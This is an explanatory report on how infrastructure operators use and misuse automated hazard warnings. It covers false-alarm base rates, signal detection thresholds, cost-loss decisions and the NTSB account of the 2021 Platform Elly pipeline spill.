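# How operators use and misuse automated hazard warnings in infrastructure decisions

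## What is an automated hazard warning, and who acts on it?

An automated hazard warning is a signal from sensors and a model, issued without human judgement, that a physical danger is present or likely. Examples include leak alarms on pipelines, flood forecasts for dams, fire-weather thresholds on power grids and earthquake alerts on railways. Most of these warnings go to an operator, the person who decides whether to stop a pump, open a spillway gate, shut off a power line or slow a train. The operator often has little time, and acting usually has a downside, so both acting and waiting can be mistakes.

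### From the river to the gate

A river might have a gauge a few miles above a dam. Dee Lurry of the US Geological Survey, which runs more than 9,000 such gauges, describes a common design. An instrument continually pushes gas through a tube that opens under water. The deeper the water above the opening, the more pressure the gas needs, so the pressure gives the height of the river, which hydrologists call the stage. The gauge usually measures this every 15 minutes, but can do so as often as every 5 minutes when the river is rising fast.

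The reading is then sent by satellite. According to Lurry, transmissions normally occur every one to four hours, and every 15 minutes in high water, while a general USGS page gives once an hour as typical. When the water isn't high, someone checking the screen may be seeing the river as it was an hour or more ago.

A dam engineer mostly wants to know the flow, the number of cubic feet of water arriving each second, but the gauge cannot measure that continuously. Computers convert stage, the height of the water, into flow with a rating curve, a graph that technicians build from occasional direct measurements. They measure depth and speed at 25 to 30 points across the river, then multiply the water's cross-sectional area by its velocity. The rating curve is a simple model, but it can go wrong in the same way as more complex ones. A flood can reshape the riverbed, after which the same stage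 corresponds to a different flow. Technicians visit each gauge about every six weeks to correct the curve, and also try to measure high flows as they happen. Between corrections, the calculated flow can be wrong even when the stage reading is accurate.

The threshold is the value at which a measurement triggers a warning or a required action. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013) advise owners of unattended dams to consider continuous monitoring of the water just above the dam (headwater) and just below it (tailwater). If the owner has an operations centre staffed around the clock, the system should also track how fast the level changes and raise an alarm when it passes a set limit. The sensor's location matters because tailwater responds more sharply to a breach than headwater does, as a failing dam empties into the channel below it.

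The alarm appears on a computer screen or a panel, often through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system through which operators watch and control remote equipment. FEMA expects the operator to check it before doing anything drastic, by comparing headwater with tailwater, looking through a camera or sending someone to the site. The dam's owner or staff then choose an emergency level. FEMA recommends four:

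- *High flow*: the river is flooding but the dam is in no apparent danger.
- *Non-failure*: something unusual needs investigation but will not by itself bring the dam down.
- *Potential failure*: the dam could fail, and there is still time to act.
- *Imminent failure*: time has run out.

In FEMA's sample table, an instrument reading beyond its predetermined value is classed only as "non-failure." The level rises to "potential failure" when the reservoir comes within a stated distance of the top of the dam, and to "imminent failure" when water flows over the dam. An instrument alarm on its own therefore prompts an investigation and some phone calls, and what happens next depends on what people find.

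At a dam, the warning eventually reaches an operator who decides how many gates to open. In a worked example from FEMA, a dam can release up to 10,000 cubic feet per second through four gates with no effect downstream. Opening a fifth gate raises the flow to 12,500 and causes minor flooding along the banks, and opening a sixth raises it to 15,000 and floods local roads. An operator who opens six gates on a false alarm floods those roads unnecessarily, but waiting too long on a true alarm leaves a fuller reservoir and fewer choices.

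### Alarms, forecasts, ranges and commands

The gauge in this example raised an alarm, which is one form of warning. The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2, as the consultancy exida summarises it on its *Alarm Management* page, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal to the operator that something is abnormal and requires a timely response. The US pipeline regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, define it as a sound or visible signal that equipment or processes are outside safety-related limits, and don't mention a response. Engineers call a signal that is technically correct but requires no action a nuisance alarm. Such a signal counts as a proper alarm under the pipeline definition but is a design fault under the ISA one.

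An alarm can also rest on a good deal of inference. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes leak-monitoring software as alerting the dispatcher to a "possible" anomaly that "may be indicative" of a release. A leak alarm therefore marks a suspicious pattern in the data, and someone still has to establish whether oil has leaked.

A forecast value is a single number about the future, such as a predicted peak reservoir inflow of 14,000 cubic feet per second at three in the morning. It comes with no threshold, so the operator or a rulebook has to supply one. An alarm uses a threshold that someone chose beforehand, perhaps years ago and for reasons the person on shift has never heard.

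Forecasters can instead give a probability or a range, such as a one-in-five chance that the inflow passes 15,000, or a likely peak between 9,000 and 17,000. They often derive these from an ensemble forecast, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. The single number gives less information than the range because it doesn't show how far off the forecast might be, even though it looks more certain.

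An automatic command goes directly to equipment, for example to close a valve or brake a train. As exida points out, engineers can set a limit to trigger a control action without raising an alarm, in which case the operator may learn of the event only afterwards. People still decide whether to override the command, or when to start up again.

### When the warning and the hazard disagree

Any warning can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table shows each combination of warning (on or off) and hazard (present or absent), along with what the operator's response leads to.

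| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System warns** | *Hit*. Acting on the warning is right. | *False alarm*. Acting on it wastes effort and may do harm. |
| **System is silent** | *Miss*. Trusting the silence leaves the hazard unattended. | *Correct rejection*. Trusting the silence frees the operator for other work. |

Warnings and silence call for different kinds of trust, which Meyer named compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the system warns, and reliance is refraining from action or checking when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

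Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested that expectation on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for "system failures". Some had no help, while others had a synthesised voice that announced failures. The voice was perfectly accurate for one group. For another, it caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. For a third, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

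The students with the false-alarm-prone aid went along with 93 percent of its true alerts and 35 percent of its false ones, so they were clearly checking the alerts. More surprisingly, they steered worse than students with the perfect aid when their aid was silent, which suggests that they kept looking down at the gauge. They had no need to, because their aid never missed a failure and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. False alarms had damaged both kinds of trust, whereas misses seemed to damage only reliance. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid also detected failures less well than those with no aid.

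The percentages are not a reliable guide for dams, because failures occurred in half of the trials. Real hazards are so much rarer that even an accurate system can raise mostly false alarms. It is also harder to interpret silence from a real system, because the river may be calm or the transmitter may have lost power. FEMA therefore wants monitoring systems to indicate a loss of power or communication, and wants staff at the dam until the link returns.

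### Dismissal, over-trust and misapplication

Operators' main errors with warnings include dismissal and over-trust. *Dismissal* is treating a true warning as false or unimportant. For example, an engineer might keep the gates shut after a high-water alarm because a sensor was faulty last month. *Over-trust* is relying on a system's warnings, or on the absence of a warning, more than its accuracy justifies. It includes what psychologists call automation bias, which is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides this bias into failing to act when there is no alert and acting on a wrong alert.

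*Misapplication* is using an output for a hazard, asset, place or decision that its designers did not mean it to cover. Suppose a tributary joins the river between the gauge and the dam. If the engineer takes the flow at the gauge as the inflow to the reservoir, he or she underestimates the inflow, even though the gauge reading is accurate. The engineer is right to trust the reading, so better calibration of trust would not have prevented the error.

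Much of the research literature sorts people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, as Parasuraman and Riley did in 1997. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor or decide badly. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with it, which can cause both misuse and disuse.

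Later researchers kept the narrow sense of "misuse". Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, define it as relying on aids too much, and disuse as relying on them too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

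Over-trust is close to misuse in this sense. Dismissal overlaps less closely with disuse, because disuse suggests general neglect, and an operator can dismiss one true alarm from a system they otherwise follow. Misapplication has no category of its own. Some cases begin as abuse, as when a manager installs a leak monitor on a line it cannot properly cover and tells staff to depend on it. The engineer with the tributary is harder to classify, since nobody designed or installed anything badly. All of these are misuse in ordinary English, but in research papers "misuse of automation" usually means over-reliance alone.

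### Operators and the other people who receive warnings

The word "operator" also causes confusion, because in US pipeline law it means the company, while the person at the screen is a "controller". *Pipeline Safety* (2009), a rule from the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), describes controllers as the employees who monitor a pipeline and direct certain actions from its control room. They watch pressures, flows and valve positions on pipelines that may run thousands of miles. They can control some equipment remotely and send people to the rest.

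When PHMSA proposed its rule, companies objected that the definition of a controller included too many people. The American Public Gas Association reported that it would cover an average of 22 percent of employees at small public gas systems. The current regulation, in eCFR's *Control room management* section, requires each company to define a controller's authority to make decisions and who else may direct or overrule the controller's technical actions.

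Power grids have a similar role. NERC's *Definition of System Operator* (2010) gives a definition, approved in 2005, that covers people at a control centre who monitor and control the electric system in real time. At a dam the work is more spread out. In FEMA's sample plan, a command centre detects incidents from alarms, an on-site operator works the gates and an engineering manager determines emergency procedures.

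Emergency coordinators may receive the same warning but face a different decision. Under FEMA's guidelines, the dam's owner detects and classifies the problem, notifies the authorities and takes action at the dam, while local authorities warn and evacuate the public. Owners should not take over evacuation, but they may arrange to alert people at a house or campsite that the water would reach within minutes. The public can generally do little except move out of the way.

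Because of this division, two people can reasonably respond differently to the same news. Once the dam's staff declare an imminent failure, FEMA allows the emergency authorities to assume that the dam has already failed, because an evacuation has to start early to be useful. The dam's staff cannot assume this, since they may still have gates to open. Later, the owner decides when the dam is stable, and officials decide when people can go home. Findings about how residents respond to sirens therefore may not apply to operators, who can check the instruments and change the hazard.

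### Accident reports as evidence

Much of what is known about how operators respond to real warnings comes from official investigations, which begin after something has gone wrong. PHMSA's rule drew on a study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The NTSB undertook the study after several pipeline accidents in which signs of a leak were evident on the SCADA system some time before the controller began to respond. The cases that prompted the study therefore all involved a delayed response.

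Accident reports alone can't show how often operators fail to act on warnings. Suppose controllers receive 200 true leak alarms over ten years and act promptly on 190, and investigators report only on the other ten, which ended in large spills. Every report would describe a slow response, and readers couldn't tell whether controllers were slow to act on 5 percent of true alarms or 50 percent. Having no reports on the other 190 alarms also weakens claims about causes. If the controller was tired in eight of the ten reported cases, that means little without knowing how often controllers were tired in the other 190.

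PHMSA notes that a proper response can prevent some accidents altogether, so those cases don't appear in accident reports. Companies do hold some relevant records, because the federal regulation requires them to identify each month the safety-related points that generated false alarms, and to keep records for inspectors. But the regulation's requirement to learn from operating experience focuses on reportable accidents and whether the control room contributed to them. FEMA gives broader advice for dams. It recommends a review after any incident, including one that ended safely, and a record of strengths as well as deficiencies.

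Hindsight can also distort investigation reports. An investigator who knows that the pipe burst can pick out the alarm that mattered and trace it back from the burst. The controller saw that alarm among others, with several harmless explanations available, and did not know whether any of them was right. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so an investigator who calls a warning clear may be describing how it looked after the outcome was known. The more reliable details in a report are those that would read the same whatever the outcome, such as the times of the alarms, the layout of the screen, and what the controller said on the phone before anyone knew about the spill.

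Laboratory experiments make up for some of the weaknesses of accident investigations. Dixon and colleagues knew the correct answer on every trial and could count every response, right or wrong. But their participants were students working in 30-second trials for $9 an hour plus bonuses, with no supervisor to call and no pipeline to shut down. The accident record is often the best evidence of how those pressures affect decisions.

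## Why can a good warning system raise mostly false alarms?

A good warning system can raise mostly false alarms because the hazard it detects is rare. A pipeline is sound nearly every time a leak detector checks it, so a small chance of error, repeated over thousands of checks, produces more false alarms than there are leaks. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed the same for cars. A crash is rarely imminent, so even a sensitive collision warning with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms.

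### Why safe and dangerous readings overlap

A simple leak detector compares the amount of oil entering a pipeline with the amount leaving it. The two rarely match exactly, even when nothing is leaking. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), a report to the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, explains that flow meters have errors and that the amount of oil held in the pipe changes with the pressure and the product. The system therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores the difference.

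An imaginary pipeline carries 10,000 barrels an hour. When it is sound, the hourly difference between the volumes measured going in and coming out averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 barrels, so about two readings in three fall within 100 barrels of zero. A leak of 474 barrels an hour shifts the whole curve up by 474. The two curves overlap slightly, so a reading of 320 barrels could be a very high one from a sound line or a somewhat low one from a leaking line, and the reading alone doesn't show which.

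Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of decision, separates two questions. One is how far apart the curves lie, which determines how good the detector can be. Statisticians measure the gap in standard deviations and write it d′ (here 4.74). The other is where to put the threshold, which Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, describes as converting evidence that is a matter of degree into a yes or a no. Moving the threshold leaves the curves where they are, so it can only exchange one error for the other. If the invented system tests once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, three possible thresholds work out like this:

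| Alarm when the difference exceeds | False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a year | Leaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 barrels | 1% | 87 | 99% |
| 309 barrels | 0.1% | 8.8 | 95% |
| 372 barrels | 0.01% | 0.9 | 85% |

To reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, engineers have to make readings taken during a hazard easier to distinguish from normal ones, for instance by using more accurate meters or combining more readings before deciding. Collecting more readings takes more time. *Wireless Gas Leak Detection and Localization* (2026) reports that in a field trial of gas sensors in Texas, a longer second-stage time window reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

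The detection rates in the table also apply only to a leak of 474 barrels an hour. If the leak is half that size, a threshold of 309 barrels detects it in only about 24 percent of tests. A detection rate therefore means little without the size of the leak.

### The chance that an alarm is true

A controller who hears the alarm wants to know the chance that the pipe is leaking. The detection rate does not answer that, because it gives the chance of an alarm when there is a leak, which is the reverse. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

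chance of a leak, given an alarm = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate per test, and p is the base rate, the chance that a leak is present during any one test.

Suppose the invented pipeline uses the 309-barrel threshold and leaks once in 20 years. For simplicity, assume each leak is tested only once. The 8,760 tests a year produce about 8.8 false alarms. True alarms average 0.0475 a year, which is 0.05 leaks a year times the 95 percent chance of detecting each one. About 1 alarm in 185 is therefore true. Over 20 years, the control room would hear about 175 false alarms and, most likely, one true one.

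The alarm is still very informative. Before it sounds, the chance of a leak in any given hour is 1 in 175,200. The alarm raises that chance about 950-fold, but a leak remains unlikely because the initial chance is so low. If the alarm stays silent, the chance falls to about 1 in 3.5 million.

Detecting more leaks would barely increase the share of alarms that are true. Even if the system detected every leak, only 1 alarm in 176 would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold while still detecting 95 percent of leaks would raise the share to about 1 in 20, but that requires a better detector. If the company instead raises the alarm threshold to 372 barrels, about 1 alarm in 22 is true, and the system misses three times as many leaks as before.

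A second detector can reduce false alarms further. Shaw and colleagues recommend using at least two methods that rely on separate physical principles, which German rules require but US companies very rarely install. Suppose the invented pipeline had two such systems, each with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate and 95 percent detection, and the controller treated an alarm as real only when both sounded. If their errors were fully independent, false alarms would fall to about one a century and roughly five alarms in six would be true, but the pair would detect only 90 percent of leaks instead of 95. Real systems probably do much worse, because a pump starting up can disturb both flow and pressure and set off both alarms. Still, the calculation shows why checking a second instrument after an alarm is useful, provided it doesn't share the first one's faults.

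### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

Shutting down a pipeline can be right even when the alarm is almost certainly false. The usual way to decide is the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts, traces to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Acting costs C whether or not the hazard is real. Waiting costs L, the loss that acting would have avoided, only if the hazard is real. If the chance of the hazard is p, waiting costs p × L on average, so acting is cheaper whenever p is greater than C/L.

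Suppose a shutdown of the hypothetical pipeline costs $50,000 and avoids a loss of $20 million, so C/L is 1 in 400. An alarm that is true 1 time in 185 has more than twice that probability of being right, so the controller should shut down every time it sounds. The company would spend about $440,000 a year on shutdowns, nearly all of them unnecessary, and avoid an average of $950,000 a year in spill losses.

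Acting on alarms at the 309-barrel threshold is better than ignoring them, but it is not the best threshold for this company. Some readings barely exceed it, and for those the chance of a leak is well below 1 in 400. The best threshold is the reading at which the chance of a leak equals C/L, about 365 barrels for these figures. The next table gives the best threshold for three companies with the same pipe, model and $20 million at stake, but different shutdown costs. One has storage tanks that keep its customers supplied for a day, and another is the only supplier to a refinery.

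| Company | Cost of a shutdown | C/L | Best threshold | False alarms a year | Leaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has storage tanks | $5,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 317 barrels | 6.7 | 94% |
| Original example | $50,000 | 1 in 400 | 365 barrels | 1.1 | 86% |
| Sole supplier | $500,000 | 1 in 40 | 414 barrels | 0.15 | 72% |

If a vendor ships all three the same factory setting, it will be wrong for at least two of them. Forecast users also need different thresholds. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a forecast with a 10 percent chance of rain. Users whose C/L is below 10 percent should take precautions and everyone else should not, and both groups are reading the forecast correctly. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning has already picked one C/L for all the users.

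Forecasters often summarise a system's usefulness as its relative economic value, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no more useful than knowing how often the hazard occurs. For the company with the $50,000 shutdown, the hypothetical leak detector scores 0.51 at the 309-barrel threshold and 0.80 at 365. Published scores usually assume that the user has chosen the best threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which deals with heavy rain, both report the value at whichever threshold turns out best for each C/L. A user who has to fix a threshold in advance can match those scores at best.

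Forecasts can also become less valuable as events become more extreme, which is usually when people most want a warning. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) tested forecasts of the AE index, a measure of magnetic disturbance at high latitudes. The basic model became less valuable, and useful to a narrower range of users, as the threshold for an event rose. A second model, which also accounted for turbulence in the solar wind, behaved markedly differently, so the loss of value is not inevitable.

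### Where the cost-loss rule breaks down

The rule needs figures that companies often do not have. In joint comments on a draft of the 2012 study, two US oil-industry associations said that pipeline companies don't routinely run such calculations because they cannot quantify the savings (API/AOPL, 2012). The associations also disputed the study's base rate. The study had given a "representative" 400-mile pipeline a 57 percent chance of a major leak in ten years, apparently by dividing 201 incidents by 350 companies, and the associations objected that pipelines differ too much for such a calculation. The base rate can change the decision. If the hypothetical pipeline leaks once in 50 years instead of once in 20, only 1 alarm in 462 is true, and shutting down for every alarm costs more than it saves.

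PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses* says companies should calculate the value of leak detection for their own lines, but puts it in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for an average 400-mile pipeline, rather than $10,000 or $1 million. An estimate that rough can justify buying a system, but it can't determine whether to act at 1 in 185 or 1 in 400.

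The rule also assumes that acting prevents the loss. The same paper suggested that, on average, at least 75 percent of a past spill had happened before the company knew about it. If an alarm on the invented pipeline came that late, a shutdown could save at most $5 million of the $20 million. C/L would rise to at least 1 in 100, and the controller should not shut down on the alarm alone, even though the alarm would be no less accurate.

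Another assumption is that one person bears both the cost and the loss. The pipeline company pays for the shutdown, but the spill may damage a farmer's land or a town's water supply. If the company expected to pay only $8 million of the $20 million loss, its C/L would be 1 in 160, and it would save money by ignoring some alarms that are worth obeying when everyone's losses are counted. The controller's stake also differs, because he or she may have to explain a needless shutdown to a supervisor.

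Controllers can usually take a step short of a shutdown, such as slowing the pumps or sending someone to look. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) extends the cost-loss model to warnings with several levels, each of which triggers a further protective action. A check with a low cost (C) justifies a low threshold, even where a shutdown does not.

Finally, the rule is based on the assumption that the controller will respond to the hundredth alarm as readily as to the first. Shaw and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can condition controllers to assume that the next one is false too. A small drop in response would be enough to change the best threshold. On paper, a threshold of 309 barrels catches 95 percent of leaks and one of 372 barrels catches 85 percent. If the extra false alarms led controllers to ignore 11 percent of the true ones,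 the lower threshold would stop no more leaks than the higher one.

### How well leak detection works in practice

In the 2012 study, Shaw and colleagues reviewed company reports of 197 releases of oil and other hazardous liquids along US pipeline routes between January 2010 and July 2012. Computational pipeline monitoring (CPM), software that infers leaks from flow and pressure readings, was working during 86 of the releases and identified 17 of them (20 percent). SCADA was working during 152 and identified 43 (28 percent).

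Even those figures may overstate the technology's performance. According to the draft that API/AOPL quoted, the 43 were cases in which SCADA "assisted" in detection. In the study's list of who noticed each release first, CPM and SCADA together account for only 23 of the 197, compared with 45 for members of the public and 38 for local company staff.

API/AOPL answered that the systems do much better on big spills. By their count, CPM and SCADA identified 12 percent of all releases but 39 percent of the larger-than-average ones (above about 700 barrels). Signal detection theory would predict this difference, because a bigger leak moves the readings further from normal. The defence is fair, but the systems still did not identify most of the larger spills.

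Thresholds may explain part of the poor record. Shaw and colleagues found that, to eliminate false alarms, companies often set thresholds so wide that, at best, only large ruptures triggered an alarm. API/AOPL replied that this was not true of every company's pipelines and noted that Shaw and colleagues had interviewed only nine of 350 liquid-pipeline companies. The interviews therefore show that the practice existed, but not how common it was.

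Newer European figures are somewhat better. *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) analyses spills reported to the oil-industry body Concawe from 1971 to 2024. Automatic systems detected 15 percent of underground spills over the whole period and 24 percent in the last ten years. Third parties found 51 percent over the whole period, partly because they sometimes caused the spill themselves by digging into the pipe. The ten-year average share of all spills detected by automatic systems rose to almost 30 percent by 2016 and then fell to about 20 percent. Cech and colleagues attribute the decline to smaller leaks, which are harder to detect, and this would mean that the detection rate can fall as pipelines become safer.

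None of these figures gives the chance that an alarm is true, because spill records leave out false alarms, as well as some leaks. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, which examines 1,976 US gas pipeline incidents from 2010 to 2024, points out that a leak enters the database only if someone detects it and it is serious enough to report. Slow leaks that nobody has found therefore don't lower the detection rates calculated from these records.

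Trials of new detectors usually include far more leaks than occur in real life. In its most balanced configuration, the Texas gas system detected 55 of 60 leaks and raised seven false alarms in three days, so roughly nine alarms in ten were true. At a plant with one leak in 20 years, the same performance would mean about 850 false alarms a year, and about 1 alarm in 18,600 would be true. The system's developers called the false-alarm rate excessive and said they wanted one a month or one a year. At one a year, about 1 alarm in 23 would be true.

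A detector's error rates can also change when a pipeline's flow conditions change. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, re-examined a machine-learned detector on a six-metre laboratory loop carrying air and water. The detector was 93.3 percent accurate when tested on flow conditions included in its training. They then trained it on 14 combinations of air and water speed, tested it on a fifteenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every combination. Accuracy fell to 59.1 percent. The detector missed 10.2 percent of leaks and raised a false alarm in 34.1 percent of the tests with no leak. At that rate, hourly tests would produce about 3,000 false alarms a year.

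## Why do operators dismiss warnings that are true?

At 16:10 on 1 October 2021, a leak alarm sounded in the control room of Platform Elly, an oil platform off southern California. The alarm was true. The platform's underwater pipeline had cracked after two container ships dragged their anchors over it in a storm nine months earlier. The controllers decided that this alarm and seven more over the next 14 hours were false. About 588 barrels of crude oil leaked into San Pedro Bay, causing an estimated $160 million in damage.

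The controllers on Platform Elly dismissed true warnings because they had seen false alarms before and expected another, and because an equipment fault that day gave them a harmless explanation. In other accidents, operators had too many alarms to follow, or had switched some of them off.

### Eight alarms in one night

The NTSB's official investigation, *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), reconstructed the night almost minute by minute. The pipeline ran 17 miles from the platform to a pump station in Long Beach. Its leak detector worked by volume balance, repeatedly comparing the oil metered going in with the oil metered coming out and correcting for changes in pressure, temperature and the level of a tank on shore. A leak makes the accumulated difference grow steadily, and the alarm sounded when that difference passed a short-term or long-term limit.

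Colleagues had woken the night-shift controller early to help with another problem, so two controllers handled the first alarm together. They left a pump running for an hour and watched the "lambdas", numbers on the screen that rise as a leak becomes more likely. When these rose, they stopped the pump, let the pipeline settle for half an hour and started again. Many of the times below are approximate.

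| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted | What the crew tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | 17:10 | 17:40 | Watched the lambdas and let the line settle |
| 17:52 | 17:53 | 19:03 | Looked for oil around the platform |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | 20:29 | Called in the pipeline superintendent, who rebooted the leak detector |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | 21:12 | Switched to the other flow meter |
| 21:23 | 21:24 | 21:44 | Found no fault in the platform's meters or valves |
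| 22:01 | 22:33 | 23:15 | Stopped the pump for about 40 minutes |
| 23:30 | 02:20 | 05:11 | Compared the meters by hand, then sent a boat to look for oil |
| 05:28 | 06:04 | Not restarted | Asked for a search in daylight |

Every restart led to another alarm within 10 to 17 minutes. In all, the pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours.

The manual comparison showed that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were leaving the platform but not reaching the shore. The boat's crew then searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights, and at 05:10 they reported that they had seen no oil. The night-shift controller restarted the pump a minute later. After sunrise, the same crew found a sheen a mile and a half long. Another vessel had reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30 the previous evening, but nobody had linked it to the pipeline or told the company.

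The company's written procedure required none of these checks before a shutdown. In bold red letters, it required controllers to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the detector indicated one, and then to isolate it by closing valves in three places. This is a stop rule, a written rule that requires a safe action when a condition is met, even if no one has confirmed the hazard. The controllers stopped the pump eight times, but they used the first seven stops for troubleshooting and did not isolate the line. About 34 barrels had escaped five minutes after the first alarm, so the NTSB concluded that following the procedure would have made the spill much smaller.

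### What the controllers believed

The controllers had several reasons to think the alarms were false. The platform and the pump station exchanged data over a microwave link that often failed, and a separate alarm sounded whenever the link dropped out for ten seconds or more. Six of these communication-loss alarms came in one two-hour period that day. The day-shift controller took the leak alarm for "just a regular loss of communication". But the NTSB examined the alarm data and found no correlation between the leak alarms and the communication-loss alarms.

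The detector also gave the wrong location for the leak, "Mile 0", which was on the platform. The crew kept looking there, and each time they found no oil, they became surer that the alarm was false. The system had only two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to the company's spill plan, the location error grew as leaks got smaller. A controller who knew this could have treated "Mile 0" as a rough estimate.

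The controllers also assumed that excess water in the pipeline had distorted the readings. A tank that separates water from oil had failed, raising the pipeline's water content from its usual 0.5 percent to about 50 percent. The crew fixed the tank at about 16:00, ten minutes before the first alarm.

Neither controller had formal training on the leak detector or had practised on a simulator. Their employer said the relevant qualification was for people who maintain the software. The employer also could not produce records showing that it had rehearsed an emergency shutdown of the line in each of the past five years.

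Long shifts may have contributed too. The day-shift controller had worked 18 hours the day before, because wildfires had delayed his colleague's journey, and had slept for about two hours. The NTSB thought fatigue had probably affected him, but it blamed the wrong response on poor training, partly because the experienced night-shift controller had agreed with him. That argument is reasonable for the first two alarms but weaker for the later ones, because the night-shift controller had been awake for about 16 hours by the end of his shift.

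### Distrust learned from false alarms

The best-known explanation for dismissal is the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening people with electric shocks. After the experimenter cancelled a shock, participants reacted less fearfully to the next threat. In one version, warnings A, B and C came in sequence over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. But participants had no instrument to consult and no way to remove the danger, which makes them more like residents hearing a siren than like pipeline controllers.

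Later experiments gave people other work to do at the same time. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students performed a demanding hand-eye task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to roughly three-quarters of alarms when three-quarters were true. The other 10 percent or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

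Matching is usually a poor strategy, even though it feels sensible. If 75 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, responding to every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while responding to a random 75 percent is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and leaves a quarter of the true alarms unanswered. On a pipeline where 1 alarm in 185 is true, a controller who matched that rate would ignore nearly all the true ones, even if a shutdown were cheap enough to justify acting on every alarm. The students never faced alarms that unreliable, so the habit may not extend that far.

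Distrust can also make people check alarms instead of ignoring them. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to its true alerts, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Students with a perfect aid took 0.41 seconds, and students with no aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds.

Checking took those students about a second because the gauge was always accurate. The crew of Platform Elly also checked, for most of the night, but they looked at the water around the platform, which could not reveal a leak miles away. Unlike the villagers in the fable, who ignored the boy, the crew responded to the alarms, but they drew too much reassurance from what they found.

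In the same experiment, false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to damage only reliance. Even students whose aid missed most failures accepted every alert it gave, and responded in 0.37 seconds. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found a similar asymmetry when they varied how trustworthy alerts and silence were. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alerts drew the pilots' gaze towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

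One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more than misses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so obvious, and often so annoying, that people come to see the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. Interruptions may also have played a part, since the aid prone to false alarms gave spoken alerts in 72 of the 80 trials and the one prone to misses in only 8. Each group had no more than eight students, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

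If distrust spreads this way, that would help explain what happened on Platform Elly. The day-shift controller said of the false indications, "it happens to us all the time", but he was talking about lost communications. The night-shift controller had also experienced false leak alarms, though the NTSB does not say how many. Frequent trouble with one alarm seems to have reduced trust in another that had a different cause.

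### A ready innocent explanation

Even an operator who trusts an alarm system will discount an alarm that seems to have a harmless cause, and this can be good reasoning. On the imaginary pipeline where about 1 alarm in 185 is true, the detector gives a false alarm in 1 test out of 1,000. If an equipment fault raised this to 1 test in 10 for a few hours, only about 1 alarm in 18,400 would be true during that time, and a controller would usually be right to keep pumping.

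But the conclusion depends on that figure of 1 in 10. The controllers on Platform Elly assumed that the water was causing false alarms, but they had no measured false-alarm rate. If a fault leaves that rate unchanged, an alarm that follows it is as informative as any other.

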